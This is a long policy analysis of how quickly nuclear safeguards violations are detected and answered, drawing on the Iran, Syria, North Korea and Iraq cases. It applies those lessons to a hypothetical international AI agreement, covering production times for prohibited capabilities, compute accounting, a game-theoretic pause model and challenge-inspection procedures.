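The claim that timely detection is the purpose of safeguards comes almost directly from paragraph 28 of the model safeguards agreement. In *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, Bytchkov and Carlson treat timely detection as a narrower, technical objective for inspection procedures. They locate the agreement's purpose in another paragraph, which is about verifying that no nuclear material goes to weapons. On that reading, a slow investigation can still serve the agreement's purpose if it reaches the right answer.

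However, they accept that paragraph 28 also states a broader aim, because it mentions deterrence. An accurate finding that would come only after a government has the weapon is unlikely to deter it from starting a weapons program, so the critic's premise is right.

Safeguards also reassure governments about their neighbors. According to DevelopmentAid's *IAEA confirms safeguards in place for 190 States in 2024*, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states was in peaceful use that year. A long dispute with Iran does not make those conclusions less useful, so safeguards would still have some value even if the critic is right about deterrence.

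### How much time others have to act

The American strategist Fred Iklé made the classic case that detection alone is not enough to deter cheating. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (RAND Corporation, 1960), he argued that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains from cheating. He developed the point in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", written mainly about a proposed ban on nuclear tests. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes Iklé's warning that a violator may think it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

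Iklé thought that merely restoring the situation that would have existed without an agreement was too weak a response to a violation. Suppose two rivals agree to stop testing, one cheats, and the other resumes its own tests when it finds out. The cheater is no worse off than it would have been without an agreement, and it had a head start. Iklé concluded that the injured country must be ready to go further, for example by building up its forces, and to accept the burden of doing so. He expected sanctions to work better on cautious governments than on adventurous ones, and he doubted that world opinion would have much effect, partly because people forget quickly.

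Iklé's test is whether the violator gains in the end, so a late but heavy punishment could still deter violations. Nuclear weapons make late punishment harder because a state that has them can threaten the governments that want to punish it.

Albert Wohlstetter, another American strategist, wrote in 1976 that controls on civilian nuclear energy must reveal a government's approach to a bomb early enough for others to respond, which is usually called timely warning. The 1946 American plan for international control of nuclear energy had been expected to provide two to three years of warning. By 1976, Wohlstetter observed, a state could legally stockpile separated plutonium oxide and be about a week's work from plutonium metal. He thought safeguards could not be effective for material that close to a weapon, however well inspectors did their job.

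India had shown two years earlier that warning is of little use to governments that have not decided how to respond. Its preparations for a nuclear explosion had been visible for at least eight years before the test in May 1974, but the United States had never decided what it would do if India went ahead. India used a Canadian-supplied reactor and American heavy water, called the explosion peaceful, and denied breaking its agreements.

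In 2005, Cochran applied the same test to the IAEA's own numbers. He considered a month too slow for detection, but thought diplomats would need even longer to stop the state. He added that the paperwork alone would take too long, since the staff must write a report for the Board and the Board must then report to the Security Council.

The Board's later record partly supports him. It found Syria in non-compliance 16 days after the IAEA's report of May 2011, and Iran 12 days after the report of May 2025. Both intervals exclude the years spent preparing the reports. They are longer than the 7 to 10 days the IAEA allows for converting metal, but well under the three to twelve months it allows for low enriched uranium.

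For a response to prevent a weapon, the following must be true:

time to notice + time to settle the facts + time to act < time to finish the weapon

A state with plutonium metal and workshops ready could finish a weapon before the next monthly inspection, so even a one-day investigation would come too late. A state starting from spent fuel may need more time. Cochran cites an Oak Ridge study that estimated four to six months to build a small, crude reprocessing plant, and about another week to produce the first 10 kilograms of plutonium. If the state took the fuel on the day construction began and inspectors noticed after three months, other governments would have between one and three months left. A more careful state would finish the plant before taking the fuel, which would leave other governments almost no time.

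A secret reactor takes much longer. Syria had worked on its reactor for about six years and still not finished it when Israel bombed it. The IAEA took 37 months to judge the building very likely a reactor. If another government had alerted the IAEA in 2002 and the investigation had been just as slow, it would have ended in 2005, about two years before the bombing. A three-year investigation can therefore be quick enough when a weapon takes this long to develop, but some routes to a weapon are so short that even a very fast investigation could end too late.

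### Whether the comparison is fair

The timeliness goals cover checks on declared material, while the long investigations in Iran and Syria were mostly about undeclared work that had already ended. A one-month goal is therefore not comparable with a 75-month investigation, because the goal concerns how often inspectors check material and the 75 months is how long they spent investigating past work.

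This is a good reply to the claim that the long investigations prove the IAEA missed its goals, but it does not fully answer the critic, because nobody could be sure at the outset that the violations were over. The IAEA began asking about Iran's undeclared locations in 2019. Its comprehensive report, which found no credible indications of an ongoing undeclared program, did not come until May 2025. Until an investigation settles whether violations are continuing, other governments have to allow for the possibility that they are.

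Nor does the reply cover Iran's declared highly enriched uranium, for which the IAEA has missed the monthly goal since June 2025.

### Acting before the facts are settled

The Board can make a finding before a case is resolved. Carlson explains that a state's refusal to cooperate can be a breach serious enough to justify one. His examples include failing to facilitate a special inspection and ignoring a Board demand for essential and urgent action. The Board made findings against North Korea in 1993 and Iran in 2025 while important questions about their nuclear material remained open.

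Governments can also act before the IAEA makes any finding. Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran over suspending enrichment in 2003, almost two years before the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance. The UN Charter lets the Security Council act whenever it determines that there is a threat to the peace, whether or not the IAEA has reached a conclusion. Israel bombed Syria's reactor seven months before the United States told the IAEA about the building.

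Israel's strike shows that a government with good intelligence and a willingness to use force can act without waiting for an investigation. It is weaker evidence about collective action, because Israel acted alone.

Collective action depends heavily on which governments feel threatened. Roberts observed in 2001 that Middle Eastern members of the NPT had shown little interest in restoring North Korea's compliance, and East Asian states little interest in restoring Iraq's. Settling the facts would not necessarily have changed this. Roberts also suspected that some governments would rather argue with the United States over its evidence than join in punishing violators.

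The Board had a similar problem with Iran between 2020 and 2022, when European governments held off on a new resolution because they wanted to protect the nuclear talks. The Board already had enough information to demand cooperation, as it had done once before, and FDD's *The IAEA's Iran NPT Safeguards Report September 2021* (2021) criticized the Board's silence for denying the agency the support it needed.

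Governments can therefore act together without a settled answer, but the lack of one gives reluctant governments a reason to wait.

### How long investigations usually take

The critic's claim that investigations take years is based on famous cases, which are famous partly because they lasted so long. Carlson notes that the Secretariat has satisfactorily resolved less serious cases of undeclared material without involving the Board. Those cases rarely attract attention, so the famous ones probably make the typical investigation look slower than it is.

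The published figures don't include the number of anomalies or their average duration. The IAEA's Safeguards Criteria set time limits for resolving anomalies at declared facilities, but these were performance targets for the Secretariat and did not bind the state. According to FDD, a facility fully met its timeliness goal only if inspectors had made the required checks, taken inventories on schedule and resolved any anomalies within the limits.

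In 2000, about 8% of the 276 facilities with direct-use material did not meet that goal. A facility fell into this group if an anomaly stayed open more than 30% beyond its limit, so the number with such a long overrun was at most:

276 × 0.08 = about 22 facilities

The true number was probably lower, because missed inspections and late inventories could also put a facility in that group. This suggests that the IAEA dealt with most accounting problems promptly, or that most facilities had no anomalies. FDD's figures do not distinguish between these explanations, and they cover only declared facilities.

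The best public evidence of how quickly the Secretariat resolves questions about possible undeclared work is the broader conclusion, which it can draw only after addressing every anomaly it has identified. The Secretariat drew this conclusion for 69 states in 2019 and 70 in 2018, according to *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020). In most of those states, it probably dealt with any new question within about a year. But these states accepted the Additional Protocol and generally cooperated, so we can infer little from them about how long it takes to investigate a state that does not.

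The same report shows that the IAEA can draw an annual conclusion about a state during a long dispute with it. The Secretariat concluded that Syria's *declared* material had remained in peaceful activities in 2019, but noted that Syria had not responded to its calls for cooperation over the bombed building.

Even some cases that reached the Board ended quickly. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, covers eight cases, and dates Romania's to 1992, South Korea's to 2004, and Egypt's to 2004 and 2005, though Carlson has Egypt's continuing until 2008. The Board did not find South Korea or Egypt non-compliant. Carlson attributes their failures to declare nuclear work partly to poor training and weak regulation, while *Exposing nuclear non-compliance* describes both cases as effectively non-compliance. The Board may therefore have closed these two cases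 quickly partly by being lenient.

Findlay wants the IAEA to publish its annual Safeguards Implementation Report, with more detail on the performance of individual states. This would help outsiders judge how typical the long investigations are, though undetected violations would still be missing from any count.

Defenders of the IAEA can also point out that in both Iran and Syria, inspectors had evidence within months of gaining access. But the first signs came long after the violations began, and for Iran's secret enrichment work the delay was more than ten years.

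The states under investigation caused much of the later delay. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) quotes the IAEA as reporting that Iran's inaccurate and sometimes contradictory explanations seriously obstructed the agency's work. The Board and its members added to the delay by waiting during negotiations and, in Syria's case, by withholding information.

The inspected state's obstruction explains the delay but does not answer the critic, because a government secretly trying to build a weapon can be expected to clear sites and give false explanations. If safeguards work quickly only when a state cooperates, they will be slowest in the cases where deterrence matters most. Inspectors resolve many anomalies quickly, so the system is not slow in general, but that is not much help against a government determined to obstruct it.

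### The cost of a wrong accusation

Some delay is worth accepting, because governments can do enormous harm if they act on a false accusation. Iraq is the clearest example. In 2003, the United States and Britain invaded the country after wrongly accusing it of having active weapons programs. Safeguards had failed in the opposite way before the 1991 Gulf War, when they missed a real weapons program there. The aftermath of the 1991 war highlighted the system's limits, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995).

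In 2002 the American government said that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. It pointed to aluminum tubes that it believed were for centrifuges, and the American and British governments also alleged that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa. Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November with broad powers from the Security Council.

On 7 March 2003, 100 days later, IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the Council that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges and that documents describing a uranium deal with Niger were not authentic. Inspectors had found no evidence of a revived program. In January, he had asked for a few more months to finish the work.

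The invasion began on 20 March, and the war killed more than 100,000 people. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons program in 1991 and found no evidence of a concerted effort to restart it.

False or unconvincing accusations also make it harder to act on later ones. Roberts described this problem two years before the invasion. In the 1980s the Reagan administration failed to persuade many allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia (the Yellow Rain allegations). In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and then failed to convince critics that anyone had been making weapons there. According to Roberts, many allies had come to see the United States as chronically unreliable in handling evidence of violations.

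The Iraqi case is a strong argument for waiting a few months, but a much weaker one for waiting years. Accurate findings took far less time in Iraq than in Iran or Syria. ElBaradei could report so much after 100 days because the Security Council had given inspectors far more access than an ordinary safeguards agreement allows, and Iraq, under threat of invasion, let them use it.

### A quick finding and a nuclear test

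Slow findings do not seem to be the main problem, because the IAEA reached a finding quickly in North Korea and still did not succeed. North Korea declared in May 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. In February 1993 the IAEA requested a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused. It announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT. The Board found it in non-compliance on 1 April, 20 days later.

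The Security Council took another 40 days to adopt a resolution, which only called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and honor its safeguards agreement. North Korea suspended the withdrawal in June 1993 but continued to restrict inspections. In 1994 it unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that prevented inspectors from working out how much plutonium the reactor had made. Cochran records that it left the IAEA itself on 13 June 1994.

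In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors. North Korea did not have to settle the 1992 discrepancies until much of the work on the new reactors was complete. The two governments could therefore stop plutonium production without first establishing how much North Korea had already made. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the American negotiator, said sanctions were instrumental in North Korea's decisions.

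The freeze lasted about eight years. The agreement collapsed in late 2002 amid American accusations that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. The IAEA reports that it could not carry out verification there from the end of 2002 until July 2007, and has not been able to since April 2009. North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006, more than 13 years after the Board's finding.

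Other governments therefore had plenty of time to respond. For eight years their response at least limited North Korea's plutonium production, but they failed to make the restraint last. Neither a faster finding in 1993 nor an exact figure for the missing plutonium would have changed that. This supports Iklé's view that deterrence depends on what governments are willing and able to do after they detect a violation.

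### The version that survives

The argument that long investigations defeat the purpose of timely detection fails because it assumes that governments need a settled answer before acting and that reaching one must take years. A narrower version of the argument is correct. When a state can finish a weapon quickly, timely detection does little to deter it if other governments insist on a full explanation before acting and let that state control how long the explanation takes.

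Faster laboratories would do little about this problem, since laboratory work is only a small part of the delay. Governments could gain time by keeping material that is days or weeks from a weapon out of national stockpiles, as Wohlstetter and Cochran wanted. They could also treat prolonged refusal of access as sufficient reason to act, which the safeguards agreements already permit. Acting on a refusal is less likely to produce a false accusation than acting on disputed intelligence, because the Board can usually establish that inspectors asked for access and did not get it. But acting on a refusal could still punish a government that has a good reason to keep inspectors out, such as a serious accident at the site.

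Iran's highly enriched uranium since June 2025 comes closest to the situation in the narrower argument. The IAEA estimates that a fully prepared state could turn such material into weapon components within one to three weeks. The Board took 15 months after its finding to report Iran to the Security Council. There is no public evidence that Iran has used that time to make a weapon, and the bombing may have left some of the uranium out of reach. But if Iran had been able to recover the uranium and had workshops ready, the Board's referral would have come more than a year too late.

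## How quickly a prohibited AI capability could be produced

Whether an investigation is too slow depends on how soon the violator could finish. The IAEA's conversion times give a rough estimate for nuclear material. An AI agreement would need its own estimate of "production time", the time a party that already has chips and staff needs to produce a prohibited AI capability.

Production time, like conversion time, is the time needed when the facilities already exist and people have practiced the work. Those conditions are a worst case for most nuclear programs, because few states without nuclear weapons have a tested workshop for making plutonium parts. They are close to normal in AI, because the leading developers already own large data centers and train new models several times a year.

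The IAEA can weigh plutonium, but negotiators of an AI agreement would have to decide whether to limit the computation used in training, a model's scores on tests of ability, or something else. The time needed to produce a prohibited capability depends on that choice.

### Where the violator starts

A party that steals or downloads a finished model hardly has to produce anything. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, are a large file. If a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer it in a little over two hours. The party then needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than it would need to train one.

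In late 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the strongest public models by some months. If developers keep releasing weights, anyone may soon be able to download any capability that only the leading companies have today. If an agreement prohibited a capability after somebody had published it, the production time would be hours, and inspectors could do little about copies already made.

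Further training of an existing model takes longer, but it can add a great deal of capability. Developers first pretrain a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to improve it at tasks such as coding. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text after the first stage, so lower is better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's loss figures alongside the models' scores on a combined index of ability tests. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5 between June 2024 and February 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly the same loss as each other, but scored 127 and 149. A party allowed to keep its current models under an agreement could therefore make them much more capable without a new pretraining run.

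Most proposals for AI agreements focus on new training on existing chips. A party without a suitable data center would first have to build and power one, which takes far longer than the training itself. But Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many small sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, could jointly carry out a large training run. They would therefore rather track chips from the factory onward than search for secret data centers.

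### A training run of 58 days

Suppose an agreement prohibits training runs of 10^26 operations or more, the threshold that California and New York use in their laws on frontier AI. Suppose also that a party has 50,000 chips, each delivering 4×10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of the peak rate of Nvidia's H100 chip.

10^26 operations ÷ (50,000 × 4×10^14 operations per second) = 5,000,000 seconds

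5,000,000 seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds per day = about 58 days

With the same chips, production from the other starting points would take the following times. The file size and the amount of further training are only illustrative.

| Starting point | Work remaining | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A copied model | Transfer one terabyte at one gigabit per second | About 2 hours |
| An existing model | Further training with 10^25 operations | About 6 days |
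| Chips and staff, but no model | New training with 10^26 operations | About 58 days |
| No data center | Construction, then new training | Construction time plus 58 days |

These figures leave out the time to prepare data, recover from failed runs and test the finished model, much as conversion times leave out transport and assembly.

An inspector would need precise accounts to detect the run in this example. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center records what its chips have done and shows that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run. The 58-day run uses about 69 million chip-hours. A country with a million such chips has 8.76 billion chip-hours a year, so a violator would need to hide only 0.8% of them. Measurement error gives the IAEA a similar problem at large plants.

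### Why the figures would not last

Most of the IAEA's conversion times date from 1977, but a table of AI production times would need constant revision, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. After one year, the 58-day run would take about 10 days:

58 days ÷ 6 = about 10 days

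A violator could also use the gain to make the run easier to hide. If the run still took 58 days, it would need only about 8,300 chips, and the violator would have to hide only 0.13% of the country's chip-hours.

The sixfold figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's *capabilities index* explains how researchers reach such estimates. They track the scores of leading models over time, work out how much of the improvement came from more computation, and credit the rest to better software. But companies usually keep their training computation secret, so outsiders have to guess it. Anthropic says outsiders have generally guessed too high for its models. If they overestimated the computation behind recent models in particular, they probably underestimated the gains from software.

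Estimates of yearly progress are much higher for reaching a level that somebody else has already reached. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives one such figure in its title. A commenter thought it reasonable that the cost of achieving given benchmark scores falls by a factor of 16 to 26 a year, but thought this overstated the real progress. At a factor of 16, the 58-day run would take less than four days after one year. The higher estimates matter if the prohibited capability already exists somewhere, because a violator would then know it can be done and might know roughly how.

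A small secret project might benefit less from better algorithms than these averages suggest. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. Switching to the Transformer helped as much as using about 6 times as much computation in a training run of 10^15 operations, and 28 times as much in a run of 10^17. If most improvements work this way, a violator that trains on a smaller scale to avoid detection will gain less from them.

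An agreement could try to slow algorithmic improvements, but a limit on large training runs would probably slow only some of them. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes innovations that developers can find only by training large models from those that take very few operations in total, though some of the latter still need many chips for a short test. Researchers could keep working on the second kind during a pause, so the time needed to produce a prohibited capability would keep falling even if everyone complied.

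### The pace of AI in late 2026

In the same article of December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were the most capable available. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in a single training run. The developer would still need a great deal of computation for experiments, so chips remain perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

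A limit of 10^26 operations could therefore permit some of the most capable models. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic has recommended since June that regulators use 10^25 instead. A lower limit covers more models but is harder to verify, because the 50,000 chips in the example could reach it in six days.

The news caused some alarm among people who follow proposals for a pause. One such proposal, Plan A from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040, with inspectors auditing data centers and research made transparent. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the two sides could safely publish new algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If dangerous models need less computation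 than the plan assumed, unmonitored clusters might be large enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the strongest may well have used more computation, and that the effect on agreements depends on how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. Another reply concluded that secret projects are easier than the plan's designers had modeled and that the pause could not last as long. Both replies are reasonable, but neither gives a reason to think the plan still has its original margin of safety.

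Other evidence concerns what models can do, whatever they cost to train. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon": the length of task, in the time a skilled human would take, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly tenfold in a year:

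2^(12 ÷ 3.6) = about 10

The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. If an agreement set its limit at ten times the current horizon, a developer that kept to the trend would pass it in about a year, or in less than four months if the limit were twice the current horizon. A secret project with fewer chips and people would presumably be slower.

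There are good reasons not to read the trend too literally. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models also do worse where judgment matters. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured and 41 times as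 long as Google's.

These criticisms weaken the case for any particular forecast, but an agreement would still have to work if the faster estimates were right. Some newer evidence also points to an acceleration. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, seven times as fast. In a separate assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR attributes most of the speedup to AI doing AI research.

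Pretraining loss alone would be a poor basis for defining the prohibited capability. A limit based on loss would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before o3, because GPT-4.5 had the lower loss (0.876 against 0.902), even though it scored 12 points worse on Anthropic's index.

### Gan's model of a verified pause

Production time is how long a party needs to make one model when it already knows how. A country that wants to overtake a rival also has to do research. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models how long that would take during an international pause, and whether the countries could detect a cheater in time. In the model, two countries, one six months ahead of the other, both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes improving its AI, its catch-up time is how long it needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped.

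The follower makes progress in two ways:

monthly progress = own research + 10.6% of the remaining gap

The second term stands for ideas that spread from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. It supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first but fades as the gap closes, so catching up takes longer than the original lead. In a simplified version, where the follower's own research runs at constant speed, the relationship is:

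catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. If u is 3.9, the result is about 2, so a six-month lead gives a catch-up time of 12 months. Gan took both figures from the AI Futures Project's worked example and fitted the full model to them.

During the pause, both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computation doubles every six months. Because research has diminishing returns, the research this computation supports doubles only every year. A secret project that starts later has more chips with which to close the same gap. The catch-up time therefore falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two, even though neither country has cheated and the visible gap has not changed.

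Gan then asks whether monitoring could deter cheating at a price both countries would pay. Each country values the possible outcomes as follows, before paying for monitoring:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own program and both countries race. It has reason to carry out its threat to restart, because it does better by racing than by waiting.

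Monitoring produces a finding at random, at an average rate of m per month while somebody is cheating. The response window, w, is the time in which a finding can still be answered. The chance of detecting the cheating within the window is:

1 − e^(−mw)

A country has no reason to cheat if its expected payoff from trying is at most 2.5. With a window of 12 months, this requires m to be about 0.032, which gives a 32% chance of detection:

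0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = about 2.5

In general, m times w has to be at least 0.383. A shorter window therefore needs more monitoring, and monitoring costs each country 27 times m. Cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings per month. That sets the shortest workable window:

0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months

The follower's catch-up time drops below this critical window 18.9 months into the pause. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but the amount needed would leave both countries worse off than if they raced. Two years into the pause, for example, the agreement would be worth 0.70 to each country after monitoring costs, compared with 1.0 from racing.

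In the model, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating only because the consequences of being caught are so severe. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Raising the chance of detection to 90% at the start of the pause would take about 0.19 findings per month and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement.

The end date depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the beginning. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, cooperation becomes safer and more valuable, and the date moves to month 25.5. If computation doubles every three months, the date comes forward to month 10.9. More evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower that has as much computation as the leader but is still six months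 behind would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for an agreement at the baseline cost.

Gan's payoffs are illustrative, so the date of 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a real pause could last. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on strategic control, and the cost of monitoring is also invented. Gan also replaces the game's milder risks with those of the underlying scenario, in which a race from the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. With these higher risks, restarting is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower win, and cooperation works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

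In the model, being overtaken during the pause also counts as a decisive loss. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced level first. A government that cared only about reaching that level first would have less to fear from cheating than the model implies.

The shrinking window is the more dependable result. It follows from the growth in computation, whatever values the governments hold, as long as the stock of chips keeps growing and the leader does not advance. An agreement that also stopped the growth in chips would remove that cause, but better algorithms could still shorten the catch-up time.

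### Time to confirm a finding

Gan assumes that every finding is true and public. Nuclear inspectors can rarely count on this, as the disputes over uranium particles in Iran and Syria showed. An AI inspector might find an unexplained power load, which the accused party could blame on a failed cooling system, or a gap in a data center's register, which it could call a clerical error.

Even true findings may not become public. Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access for its assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors' work. A government under inspection would have the same motive, and its rivals might have to trust a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

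If the other country waits for confirmation before it restarts, the delay comes out of the response window. Gan includes a delay for carrying out the restart but none for confirming the finding. The calculation below is not in Gan's paper. It subtracts the critical window from the catch-up time, on the assumptions that a restart is immediate once the finding is confirmed and that Gan's other inputs hold:

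longest affordable confirmation = catch-up time − critical window

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Longest confirmation, baseline monitoring cost | Longest confirmation, half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 5.1 months | 8.6 months |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.7 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 | 5.74 | None | 2.3 months |

Gan's results for a slow restart provide a check on the method, because the two kinds of delay have the same effect in the model. A two-month restart moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to month 10.9. This is consistent with the table, where the longest workable delay at month 12 is slightly less than two months.

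Confirming a finding leaves less time to act on it, even when the confirmation succeeds. Suppose monitoring at the start of the pause is just enough to deter cheating when findings need no confirmation. If every finding instead takes three months to confirm, only those made in the first nine months are useful, and the chance of catching cheating in time falls from 32% to 25%. The expected payoff from cheating rises to 2.65, above the 2.5 from complying. The countries could restore deterrence by paying for a third more monitoring, which they can still afford at the start of the pause.

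Most of the nuclear cases took longer than these periods. The judgement on Syria's reactor took 37 months, the one on Iran's undeclared sites took 75, and even the quick finding on North Korea took about 11. Inspectors in Iraq, where they had special powers, came closest, needing 100 days (3.3 months). At the baseline cost, that would be short enough at the start of Gan's pause but too long a year later.

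An AI investigation might be faster than a nuclear one, since inspectors could check computer records without waiting for a laboratory. It might also be slower, because a violator can delete a model or move a copy abroad, and training leaves no equivalent of uranium particles in the soil. There are no past investigations from which to estimate how long one would take. Unless the parties agree on procedures that let them confirm a violation faster or act without confirmation, the accused party would largely control how much time is left to respond.

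## Compliance procedures for an AI agreement when a dispute can outlast the violation

IAEA safeguards set no deadline for a state's explanation or for the Board's decision. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran set deadlines of hours, days or weeks for parts of a dispute. But no state has used the convention's inspection procedure against another, and European governments triggered the Iran deal's sanctions clause only after Iran had openly exceeded the deal's limits for six years.

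### Challenge inspections of suspected chemical weapons sites

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any party can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place on another party's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. A party that only has questions can ask for clarification, which the other state must provide within 10 days.

The accused state's allies have little chance of blocking an inspection. The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can stop one only if at least 31 of its 41 member states vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Part X of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site) gives the rest of the timetable.

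| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The accused state learns which site inspectors will visit | At least 12 hours before they reach the country |
| It begins recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after they arrive |
| It lets inspectors into the site | 108 hours after they arrive |
| Inspection | 84 hours, unless the accused state agrees to more |
| Final report | 30 days after the inspection |
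| The Executive Council's judgement | None |

With the minimum notice, inspectors would be inside within five days, and their final report would be ready about 39 days after the notice.

Governments have accused each other of violations without requesting an inspection. Cuba, for example, accused the United States of breaking the convention at its base in Guantánamo Bay. Governments probably hesitate to request an inspection because they must give their evidence, which could expose an intelligence source. If inspectors found nothing, the accused state would look innocent, and it could demand an inspection in return.

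In April 2018 the United States and its allies bombed sites in Syria a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and questions one of the targets they chose. Some officials and analysts had warned years earlier that challenge inspections would lose their credibility if nobody used them.

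The procedure lets the inspected state protect its secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers before inspectors enter a room. Inspectors can still take samples at a chemical plant, but this part of the procedure would work badly for AI because the computers at a data center probably hold most of the evidence.

### The Iran deal's 24 days and 30 days

The Iran deal's access procedure covered places that Iran had not declared. The IAEA would first ask Iran to explain its concerns, with no time limit. If the answer didn't satisfy the agency, it could request access, and only that request started the clock:

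14 days for Iran and the IAEA to agree + 7 days for the Joint Commission to decide + 3 days for Iran to comply = 24 days

The Joint Commission had eight members: Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, the European Union, Russia and China. Five votes were enough, so the Western members could outvote the other three. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the Europeans had only four votes.

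There is no public record of the IAEA taking a dispute through the full 24-day process for resolving access disputes under the Iran nuclear deal. When Iran refused access to two sites in 2020, the agency went to its Board instead, and inspectors waited seven months. Critics of the deal had feared that Iran could clean up a site in 24 days, while defenders replied that uranium traces are hard to remove. An AI developer could delete a model in minutes, so 24 days would be far too long unless someone else already held a record of what had been run on the chips.

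The deal also set a deadline for punishment. Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted earlier UN sanctions on Iran but let participants in the deal bring them back through a procedure called snapback. Once a participant complained of significant non-performance, the Council had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, they returned automatically. A permanent member therefore could not use its veto to protect Iran, as it normally could for an ally, because vetoing the resolution would help restore the sanctions.

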